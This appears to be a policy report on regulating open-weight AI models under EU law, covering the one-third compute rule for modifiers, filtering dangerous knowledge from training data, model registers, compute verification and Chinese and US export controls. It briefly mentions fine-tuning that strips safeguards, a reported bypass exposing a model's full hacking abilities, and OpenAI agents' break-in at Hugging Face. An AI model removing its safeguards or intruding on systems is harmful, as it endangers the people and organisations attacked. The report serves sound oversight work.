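Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the limit for modifying it is about 10^24 FLOP. Suppose a hospital group fine-tunes the model's 32 billion active parameters on 100 million tokens of medical letters, as much text as several hundred novels. By the usual formula, this takes 6 × 32 billion × 100 million, or about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. That is about 50,000 times less than the limit, which the group would need more than 5 trillion tokens to reach. If the group didn't know the original compute and had to use the lower fallback limit, it would still be about 1,700 times below it.

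This is a reasonable result for the hospital group. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that modifications needing almost no compute can also weaken a model's safeguards.

Very few modifications exceed the one-third limit, but at least one well-known product probably has. In March 2026, Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, released a coding model called Composer 2. After users noticed references to Kimi, the company confirmed that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base. Cursor's own training therefore took about three times as much compute as the original, or nine times the limit. For Composer 2.5, released in May on the same base, *Model Drop*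 (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's share at 85% of the total, which is nearly six times the original compute.

Composer may even be a systemic-risk model. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters at a time, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the same number as K2. If training K2.5 took at least as much compute as training K2, the total training compute is at least 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for Composer 2 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP for Composer 2.5. These figures are rough because they rest on rounded percentages and Cursor may not count compute as the Commission does.

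Cursor could reply that a coding model isn't general-purpose. Hacker and Holweg report that the Commission's consultation paper listed code-only models as an example of narrow models. The final guidelines leave coding out of their examples and count code as text. Hacker and Holweg argue, convincingly, that a model able to write software for banks, hospitals and cars is not narrow in any useful sense.

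If Composer does qualify, the rule works much as intended. Cursor has the resources to document its training, and the AI Office can easily find the company. The Commission's template for the public summary also calls for modifiers to name the original model, so customers wouldn't have to discover the connection to Kimi themselves.

It may be less obvious who the modifier is. Moonshot said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. When training runs on someone else's platform, the guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment, in which control over the weights may be important.

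The one-third rule fits distillation badly. Hacker and Holweg would treat a distilled model as a new one, with full duties for whoever made it. But developers often distil by fine-tuning an existing open-weight model on a stronger model's answers, as DeepSeek did with its six smaller models in January 2025. This is a minor modification when measured by compute, even if the open-weight model gains abilities that its original developer never tested.

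### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

A developer who expects others to fine-tune its model can try to keep a dangerous ability out of the weights from the start. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, TNW reported in October 2026. The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement between the two.

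Experiments on biology have been more encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters each from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without texts related to biological threats. An automatic filter first flagged texts containing suspicious terms, and a small language model then classified the flagged texts. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute. The filtered models did worse on tests of the removed subject but as well as the others on unrelated tests.

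The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens about the subject. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose safeguards were added after training. The original training had used about 550 billion tokens, so even the longest attempt was about 600 times below the one-third threshold. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for example through a search tool.

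Anthropic reported a smaller effect in August 2025. Its researchers filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would have given 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the models' advantage over guessing, and it hardly changed their results in other subjects. Both experiments used models far smaller than K3.1 Pro, and a larger model may be better at working out what the filter removed.

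Hacking skill is probably harder to filter out than dangerous biology, which seems to depend more on specific facts. A model that can write and repair complex software already has much of what an attacker needs, and its developer can't remove that skill without ruining the product. Moonshot's result fits this explanation, although a single test can't confirm it. Filtering also takes knowledge away from defenders, who have to understand an attack to stop it.

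EU law doesn't require developers to filter training data, but the provider of a systemic-risk model can choose filtering as one way to reduce risk. The one-third rule is a good reason to consider it, because most people who fine-tune a published model have no duty to preserve its safeguards. A safeguard that is hard to undo is therefore more useful than one that depends on their cooperation.

### Why the rule spares small developers

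By 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to Gomes, and its users were increasingly adapting existing ones. Most adaptations are harmless or useful, such as teaching a model Maltese or a law firm's vocabulary. If everyone who adapted a model had to take on a provider's duties, many would give up or rent a finished product from a large company. A high limit lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without an excessive burden, as the Commission wants.

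The AI Office couldn't supervise so many people anyway, since it has only a few dozen staff to evaluate models. *Beyond Training* cites work by Williams and colleagues, who think voluntary guidance and duties for the original developers should come before direct regulation of people who adapt models. This order also makes sense for controlling proliferation, because only the original developer can act before release.

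Still, the compute test treats someone who removes a model's safeguards the same as someone who teaches it Maltese. The alternatives are meant to distinguish between the two or to put the duty on somebody else.

### Judging the change by its risks

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third limit but add a second way to become a provider. Every modifier would briefly review whom the change could harm, a step they call consequence scanning. If the review revealed a major new risk, the modifier would become a provider however little compute it had used. A manufacturer that fine-tuned a model on ordinary machine data would normally not become a provider, but a company that trained a chatbot on hate speech would. A company that connected a model to a nuclear regulator's files would probably become one too, although a compute test would miss this change because it requires no training.

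They also propose running the same tests on the original and the modified model, so that any difference shows what the modifier is responsible for. Small firms could rely more on templates and codes of conduct.

This proposal follows the purpose of the Act more closely than a test based on compute alone. Its weakness is that people would judge their own work. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour unexpectedly. A short review on paper could easily miss such a change, and thorough testing of every modification would bring back the burden the Commission wanted to avoid.

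EU law already uses a test of this kind for high-risk systems, and CERRE shows how difficult it can be to apply. In one example, a retailer buys software that ranks applicants for shop jobs, then uses it to assess existing staff for promotion and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification, which can make the retailer the provider of a new high-risk system. It is much less clear whether lowering the score needed for the shortlist would have the same effect.

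In such cases, an authority can at least compare the changed software with the version its provider originally assessed. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no such assessment. For downloadable models, the published original could serve as the baseline, which makes the joint testing that Hacker and Holweg propose more practical than for a closed model.

### Duties for hosting sites

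Many altered copies spread through websites such as Hugging Face. Hacker and Holweg want hosting services to have duties similar to those in the Digital Services Act, such as some moderation and a way to report harmful models. A host can't test two million models, but it could examine those that attract many downloads or complaints. Publishers of models without safeguards often advertise this, so many of these models would be easy to find.

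Hosts would also need a clear legal standard. A person who publishes a copy without safeguards usually has no duties as a provider, so the copy probably doesn't break the AI Act. The EU could forbid people to knowingly publish such copies of systemic-risk models. This would give hosts a definite rule to enforce without restricting ordinary fine-tuning. The rule would need an exception for security work, because safeguards can obstruct legitimate defence, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

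### Liability for modified products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software and AI. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, counts as a manufacturer. People can claim compensation from that company if the modified product is defective and causes death, injury, damage to consumers' property or loss of their data. Other harms, such as defamation or discrimination, fall under other national rules.

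Hacker and Holweg want the same modifications to trigger duties under the AI Act and liability under the directive. This would make the law easier to follow, but the proposal depends on their broader test. If courts adopted the Commission's one-third figure for both laws, most modifiers would also escape liability as manufacturers, and victims would have to rely on national law, where they usually have to prove fault.

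Liability is a good incentive for a firm that sells a fine-tuned medical chatbot, because the firm has money to lose and may need insurance. Gomes notes that liability does not address non-commercial misuse. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it would not normally cover a volunteer who uploads an altered model. If a criminal used that model to attack a company, the company would first have to find out which model the criminal used and who altered it.

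### Rules on the final use

Rules on use don't depend on how much somebody has changed a model. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system as soon as it uses ChatGPT for initial screening of a few job applicants, even if it doesn't change the model and checks the results by hand. CERRE is less certain about personnel staff who use a general assistant to summarise CVs, and warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers. The ban on nudification tools also applies however little compute somebody used to adapt the image model.

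For a modified copy inside a commercial product, such rules are probably more useful than the one-third test, because the seller is responsible for the product whether it changed the model a lot or not at all. But they do little about someone who only publishes the modified copy or runs it at home.

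## Registers of models

When investigators find an altered model in a product or learn that one was used in a cyberattack, they need to know which model it came from, who developed that model and whom to contact. Governments can answer such questions about cars, aircraft and medicines because they keep registers of them. The EU has no general register of AI models. It is building a public database of high-risk AI systems and receives confidential notices about the most powerful models. The AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of those models.

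### What the EU records now

Articles 49 and 71 of the AI Act require the provider of a high-risk system, such as recruitment software, to register it in a public EU database before placing it on the market. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems. Entries for police, migration and border systems go into a non-public section. An entry names the provider and describes the system's purpose, but it has no field for the model the system uses. A search for "Kimi" would therefore not reliably find recruitment tools built on it.

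The European Commission wanted the Omnibus to reduce registration for systems that work in a sensitive area but perform a task that is not high-risk, such as sorting job applications by date. Parliament and the Council kept the duty to register them. Otherwise, a company could have decided that its product was exempt without anyone outside knowing. The database is late and will open only in mid-to-late 2027, according to *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Henning, 2026). The delay does little damage because the duties for these systems begin in December 2027.

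The notices about systemic-risk models matter more for the spread of models. The European Commission's *Article 52*, as amended in July 2026, requires a provider to show, in a notice due within two weeks, that its model meets the condition for systemic-risk status. If the Commission finds such a model that the provider has not reported, it can designate the model itself.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It sets no deadline and does not specify what an entry should contain. The Commission had apparently not published the list by early December 2026, although it should already have much of the material. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office has been receiving information from providers of these models since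 August 2025.

Without the list, a company that wants to retrain Kimi K3.1 Pro can't look up whether the model is in the top tier, which it may need to know to apply the one-third rule.

### What a fuller register would contain

Even a complete list would leave out capable models below the threshold, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. A fuller register could start at 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's existing indicator for a general-purpose model. Training a model with that much compute cost about $70,000 at 2024 prices, based on the estimate of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP. Filling in a short form would probably be a small burden for a developer with that budget.

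Each model would also need a stable identifier, as a search for training summaries showed in August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin describes the search in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The researchers found some of the 39 summaries almost by accident, and OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act. Google had published one document for a whole family of models that it had trained in significantly different ways. OpenAI had a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers could not tell whether Sol legally needed its own. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer for which they found a summary.

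A register could give every model a number and store a cryptographic hash of its weights, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single weight produces a completely different one, so anyone with a copy could check whether it was exactly the registered version. For a fine-tuned copy, investigators would have to compare the weights directly, which is often possible because light fine-tuning changes them only slightly.

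The register entry for a modified model should also name its parent model. Hugging Face already lets uploaders name a model's parent, but this is voluntary. A compulsory entry for Cursor's Composer 2 would have named Kimi K2.5 from the start. The amended Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs, so the provider could copy the supplier's name into the EU database.

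The last addition to the register would be a named contact who can respond to security warnings. Developers outside the EU don't need a representative there if their models qualify for the open-source exemption, so a hospital that finds a serious flaw in one of these models may have nobody to contact.

### Registering a model or asking permission

In 2023, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and the publisher Tim O'Reilly made an early proposal for a national register in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. They argued that governments knew too little about large models to regulate them well. Under their plan, developers would tell the government about their models' size, training and known abilities, but would not have to publish their secrets.

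*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser, Cheng and Hadfield, 2024) proposes a more detailed version. The register would record a model's architecture, size, training compute, training data and test results. It would be enforced mainly by requiring other companies to use only registered models, with fines as a second resort. This requirement would put pressure even on a developer that ignores fines, because the developer would still need customers.

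Registration requires a developer to inform the government about a model, while licensing requires it to wait for permission. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) proposed registration and reporting to keep regulators informed, and discussed licences as a way to enforce safety standards.

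Licensing is the stronger tool for open-weight models, since refusing a license before publication can keep the weights from spreading. But the regulator must first decide what is safe enough and then test each model quickly, which would strain the AI Office's small evaluation unit. A slow procedure would also hurt a new company more than Google, which has the money and lawyers to wait.

The EU could combine the two by requiring registration followed by a short waiting period. Its merger rules work roughly this way. Companies notify the Commission of a large merger and normally wait 25 working days, unless it opens a longer investigation. The same wait before publishing a systemic-risk model's weights would have given the AI Office five weeks with K3.1 Pro instead of twelve days. Five weeks is still short for thorough testing, but the Office could extend the wait in doubtful cases.

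### What other governments have tried

China and the United States have both required developers to report on their models, but for different reasons.

| Scheme | What triggers it | What the authority receives |
|---|---|---|
| China, since August 2023 | A public generative AI service that could influence opinion | A security assessment and a filing before launch |
| US federal rule, October 2023 to January 2025 | Training, or planning to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP; owning a very large computing cluster | Details of training, security, test results and who holds the weights |
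| California, since January 2026 | Release of a model above 10^26 FLOP; serious incidents | Incident reports and, from large developers, summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York, from January 2027 | Similar to California | Incident reports and a statement of who owns the developer |

China's Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, had accepted filings for 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. Another 105 apps had gone through a simpler local registration because they used a model that was already on file. These apps must display the model's name and filing number, so a user can look up the parent model. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies that build on someone else's model were also to choose one on file. McKernon and colleagues later recommended something similar.

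The procedure is officially a filing, but it works much like a licence because a company can't lawfully launch the service before completing it. Much of the testing concerns prohibited content, including political content. Under the 2024 standard, a model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. The filing applies only to services offered to the public in China, so it doesn't cover research that never reaches the public or a company that only uploads weights to Hugging Face.

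The American rule, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, was better suited to tracking models because it required developers to report who owned and possessed the weights of their most powerful models and how those weights were protected. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was only 10^23 FLOP. The protein model ESM3 was well above that threshold but far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

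In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly and expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had completed the rule. Ansari concludes that the order showed such reporting to be administratively workable, but nobody had tested whether the reports would be accurate if a company wanted to deceive. The order lasted only 15 months because a president can revoke a predecessor's orders. An EU register set up by regulation would be harder to abolish.

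California's law has no register, but it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This requirement covers models that the EU rules may miss until release. Huxiu notes that California's law also counts compute used for retraining and that a newer Illinois law lists development as one of its triggers, although the main disclosure duties in these state laws still begin with deployment. California's threshold is probably too high to cover K3.1 Pro.

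### How to check the declared compute

The training compute listed in a register is only as accurate as the figures developers supply. For an open-weight model, anyone can read the number of active parameters from the published files, so the main missing figure needed to check the compute is the number of training tokens.

If the developer rented its chips, the cloud company's bill is a good place for an inspector to start. Training a model with 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours on H100 chips running at half their maximum speed. But chips' real speed varies so much that the same number of chip-hours could produce any total from 4 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The inspector could use the bill to catch a developer that declared a tenth of its real compute, but would also need records of how fast the chips ran to decide a case near the threshold.

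Ansari rates 20 methods on a four-point scale and considers checks based on cloud records possible now, as the records already include the type of chip, the hours and the power used. However, each cloud company sees only its own customers, and a developer that owns its data centre has no cloud bills. Mondaq explains that the AI Office sends requests for information about a model to the model's provider. The Office would therefore ask the developer for its cloud bills, and a dishonest developer could leave some out.

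Cloud companies could also identify customers who want large amounts of computation, as banks identify people who open accounts. They would ask who owns the customer's company and what the chips are for. Egan and Heim, whose work Ansari cites, suggest adding up each customer's chip-hours and issuing a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Ansari expects this to be feasible soon. The main loophole is that a customer can divide the work among several cloud companies, so the companies or a regulator would have to combine the totals.

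Software can recognise training from the way chips use power and exchange data. In one test it was right 95% of the time across ten types of model, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Electricity meters are even harder to avoid, since 10,000 H100 chips alone can draw about 7 megawatts. But a meter can't distinguish an AI model from a climate simulation. Ansari found no published figures on how often metering would raise a false alarm.

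An auditor could compare purchase records and electricity bills with the training logs and the intermediate versions that developers save during training. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that inspectors also repeat small, randomly chosen parts of the training. If the result matched the next saved version, the developer's account would be much more credible. Ansari places cryptographic proofs of training among the least mature methods, so an auditor today would have to rely mostly on documents and access to the company's computers.

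The most direct method is to count operations on the chip itself. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters for this, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and an owner might manipulate them through the chip's internal software. One proposed design would add 10,000 small security circuits to each chip, taking up less than 1% of its area. Each circuit would reduce an allowance as the chip worked.

No working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had the feature. If manufacturers had started in April 2026, the system would be ready between late 2031 and 2034. By then, more companies and countries may be producing chips, which would make a common requirement harder to impose. For the next few years, the EU could realistically rely on bills, audits and requests for information.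 These may be enough for a company that wants to keep doing business in Europe.

### A published model and a stolen copy

Kimi K3.1 Pro would be easy to register. The entry could list Moonshot as the developer, K3 as the parent model, a hash of the published files, and a contact. The AI Office would receive the training compute figure in confidence and could decide which tier the model belongs to. If the EU's cybersecurity agency then found that K3.1 Pro could help with a new kind of attack, the Office could use the entries for modified versions to warn their developers. The warnings could reach many of the companies with products on the market, but not everyone with a copy.

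Suppose an employee secretly copies an unreleased model of the same size and sells it to a criminal group. The group needs at most about 70 chips to run it. Running for a year at half their maximum speed, 70 H100s would perform only about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, roughly a ninth of the EU's threshold. The American rule applied to clusters equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. Monitoring designed to detect the training of large models would therefore almost certainly miss a group that was only running one.

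Customer checks might help if a criminal group rented its chips, because a cloud company could refuse a customer with a false identity. The company would learn much less from a customer's use of a model than from a long training run. *Beyond Training* points out that use can consist of huge numbers of small automatic requests, and that inspecting them intrudes on customers' privacy. None of the 20 methods it assesses would be adequate against a state that ran the model itself. A criminal group with its own chips would avoid the cloud company.

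The register could help the police solve the theft, though it would not have prevented it. If they later seized the group's computers, the hash could show that the files matched a registered model, provided the developer had registered it before release. The police would then know which company to contact. A record of who had authorised access to the weights, like the one in the American rule, could help them find the employee.

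### Burden, secrecy and unregistered models

Open-source developers could reasonably object to filling in another form after their experience with Parliament's 2023 proposal. Registration would be a nuisance for the many people on Hugging Face who have made only a small change to a model. The EU could limit the full form to original models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. For modified versions, a website could create a short entry automatically from the uploader's account and the parent model. Volunteers should be able to give an email address for their project without publishing their names.

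Larger companies may worry more about trade secrets. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that large providers had been hesitant to share information with the Office, including the mandatory training summary, while some smaller ones had been more forthcoming. A competitor could learn something useful from exact figures for compute and training data. The register could keep those figures confidential and publish only the model's name, number, parent, release date and contact. Some companies would prefer to hide the parent too, but their customers have a good reason to know it.

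A confidential register would attract spies, so the AI Office would have to protect it well. The register should never hold the models' weights, because a hash is enough to identify a file and nobody can reconstruct a model from its hash.

The hardest objection to answer is that criminals won't register their models. McKernon and colleagues suggest allowing other companies to use only registered models, which would at least make unregistered ones difficult to sell. If the rule also applied to websites and cloud companies, developers of unregistered models would lose their easiest ways to reach the public. But legitimate models that somebody had forgotten to register could disappear too, so developers would need time to correct the mistake. Small models would still be easy to pass between private computers, and a group that had already downloaded K3.1 Pro could keep using it without a website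 or a new entry in the register.

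## China's draft export licences for model weights

Export licensing can stop a model from leaving its country, unlike a register that records who developed it. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed requiring export licences for the core technology of the country's most capable models, including their weights. If Beijing refused a licence for a new Kimi model, Moonshot could not lawfully put the weights on Hugging Face, and the EU would have no downloaded copies to deal with. Under the draft, however, open releases would receive almost immediate approval.

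### What needs a licence

China has a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. ChinaTalk notes that recent additions mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials. The draft update would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, China would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17.

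For large models, the licence requirement covers the weights, important intermediate versions saved during training, the source code, the architecture, and methods for making training and use more efficient. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the requirement applies to a model if the developer used at least 10^26 FLOP to train it, if it has at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

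A separate entry covers models based on their training data. China would ban the export of models trained on its "core data" and require a licence for those trained on "important data", which its internet regulator broadly defines as information whose leak could endanger matters such as national security or social stability. The weights could therefore need a licence even if the data never left China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe an exception for models if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer meets several safety conditions. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) presents the data and size tests as a single condition, but both law firms list them as separate tests, and that reading makes the draft much broader.

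The proposed bans also cover AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would need only a licence, probably because defenders use it too.

The Commerce Ministry says it wants to keep dangerous technology away from criminals and other non-state groups, and to keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on leading models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. Preventing misuse would be a strong reason to cover openly published weights, since anyone can obtain them, but protecting secrets would be a weak one, since publication already gives away much of the secret.

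### How the route abroad changes the result

Under the draft, a company exports a model when it moves the restricted technology itself out of China, but not when it lets a foreigner use the model on a Chinese server. The table shows what this would mean for a developer whose model meets one of the three tests and whose training data raises no problem.

| What happens | Treatment under the draft |
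|---|---|
| Foreign customers use the model through an API, an app or a website | No licence |
| The developer puts a lightweight version on customers' devices | No licence |
| The developer publishes new weights for download | Automatic licence |
| The developer runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| The developer gives unpublished weights to a foreign cloud company | Ordinary licence |
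| Somebody passes on weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

Automatic licensing would basically let a company export as soon as it files, according to the ministry's answers reproduced in *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

This is a backwards way to limit proliferation. The developer would need an ordinary licence to give the weights to a foreign cloud company, which knows its customers and can cut them off, but would get an automatic licence to offer them for public download, which nobody can supervise. The developer could also publish the weights first, and the cloud company could then download them. The policy makes more sense if Beijing wants foreign programmers to keep building on Chinese models, and ChinaTalk credits openness with much of those models' popularity abroad.

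Even with an automatic licence, the government would learn about a release in advance, and officials might find a way to delay a model that worried them. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said it was unclear what the fast procedure would mean in practice (quoted in Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). The procedure would not be available for technologies on the banned list, so a developer could not use it to publish a prohibited hacking tool.

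### Registration and events since October

The licences are still a proposal, but a temporary duty to register exports took effect on 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue applies. Exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign entity take control of it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example. Exporters must also register exports that they had begun but not completed by 16 October.

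ChinaTalk found no precedent for such a temporary scheme in earlier revisions of the catalogue and suggests that the ministry is collecting data before deciding what to license. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover open releases.

On 22 October, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. The procedure can therefore take less than a week, although an official report about two successful companies is not evidence about refusals. DeepSeek had no model above two trillion parameters, so it may have registered because of the ranking test or out of caution. In early November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which exceeds the parameter limit. Moonshot presumably had to register the model, but neither the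 company nor the ministry appears to have announced whether it did.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and the ministry had apparently not published a final version by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) described the scope as undecided on 1 December, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) treated the catalogue as a proposal two days later. The ministry has acted faster on humanoid robots. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) reports that it announced binding controls on some of them on 30 November, to take effect a month later.

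Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have weaker offensive hacking abilities, and that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. They link these changes to the proposed ban on exporting attack tools.

The connection is plausible but hard to prove. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro a week after the draft appeared, which left very little time to remove material from the training data and retrain the model. The company may have had earlier warning, since the ministry said in its published answers that officials had consulted the main companies beforehand. Alibaba also has a commercial reason to keep its best model closed, because customers then have to pay Alibaba to use it.

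### Which Chinese models meet the tests

Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs use about twice the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk but only a fifth of the threshold in China's draft. No Chinese model released by 20 October met the draft's compute test, so at first the draft would cover models only through its other two tests.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters, well above the limit of two trillion, but the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP is much harder to reach. The model uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, so by the usual formula Moonshot would have to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. That is about ten times the 15.5 trillion tokens it used to train Kimi K2.

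| Model | Total parameters | Above the EU's 10^25 FLOP | Above China's 10^26 FLOP | Meets China's parameter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | About 1 trillion | No | No | No |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Close to the line or above it | No | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | Probably | Probably not | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2.4 trillion | If trained on more than about 17.5 trillion tokens | No | Yes |

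On 20 October, ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since joined them. Dawn's *China's Moonshot unveils world's 'largest' open AI model, Kimi K3* (2026) puts DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 at 1.6 trillion each, so this test would not cover them.

The parameter limit will soon cover many more models if developers carry out their plans. MiniMax has been working on a model with 2.7 trillion parameters, and Alibaba announced in September that it would develop models with 5 to 10 trillion. Other developers could keep their models to 1.9 trillion parameters to avoid the limit.

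The ranking test would be harder to avoid in this way. It could cover a small, efficient or distilled model that falls below both numerical limits, whereas the EU can cover such a model only if the Commission designates it. The draft mentions overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety and training efficiency, but it names no official ranking. K3.1 Pro came 13th among all models and first among open-weight ones on Agent Arena, which rates how well models carry out long tasks for real users, as IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports. That places it outside the top ten the test would cover, but another ranking might place it inside.

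Outside testers also normally rank a model only after they can use it, so a model may not have a ranking yet if its developer publishes the weights on the first day. The test works better when a company offers an API first, as Moonshot did. A model stops meeting the test once enough better models appear, as with the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities.

A developer whose model crosses the EU threshold must assess and reduce its risks, but can then decide whether to publish the weights. Under China's draft rules, a developer whose model met the tests would need a government licence first. But the Chinese government would decide according to China's interests, and European regulators would have no say.

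### American controls on weights and on access

The United States issued its own rule on weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* explains that the rule covered advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models. The government wanted to keep leading models from people who might use them for biological weapons, cyberattacks or mass surveillance. The threshold was 10^26 FLOP, the same as in China's draft.

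The rule did not apply to published weights. OpenAI might have needed a licence to copy a closed model to a data centre in some countries, while Meta could have put an equally capable model online for the whole world. The exemption made some sense, since controlling a file that anyone can download achieves little. But it left developers to decide whether to publish, so the rule covered only private transfers. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, so there is no evidence of how well it would have worked.

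A year later, the same administration went further than the rule it had scrapped. On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) confirms that the company withdrew both models to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 pm and covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it disabled the models for everybody.

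The US government was reportedly concerned about a way to bypass the models' safeguards that gave users access to the models' full hacking abilities. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department for the first time treated an AI model as an item under export law and access to it as an export. China's draft, by contrast, exempts access through APIs and apps.

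On 26 June, the department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a group of trusted American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described as two weeks of close work with the company (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

The order took effect almost immediately because both models ran on servers under Anthropic's control. It also cut off every lawful customer. A similar order covering Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been useless once the weights were public.

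### What the EU's dual-use regulation covers

The EU already controls exports of sensitive technology under Regulation (EU) 2021/821, known as the dual-use regulation. Dual-use items are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, such as some lasers, chemicals and encryption products. A company needs a licence from its national authority to export an item on the regulation's list from the EU. Emailing a file or making it available online to someone outside the EU also counts as an export, so the regulation could apply to model weights if they were on the list.

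The list has no entry for the weights of general-purpose models, even after the 2025 update added quantum computers and more equipment for making chips. It mostly follows agreements between governments in groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use technology.

A few existing entries might cover a specialised model. One covers software specially designed to create or control programs that break into computers, so a model trained by a spyware company only for that purpose could qualify. Mistral's Large 4 would be much harder to fit in, because Mistral designed it for general use. It is also debatable whether weights count as software, which the regulation treats as a set of instructions, or as technology, the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. The American rule of 2025 classified them as technology.

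National authorities can also require a licence for an unlisted item, for example if the exporter knows that the buyer wants it for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. EU countries may add their own controls on public security grounds. These powers suit a sale, where the exporter can question the buyer, but when Mistral publishes weights, it does not know who will download them.

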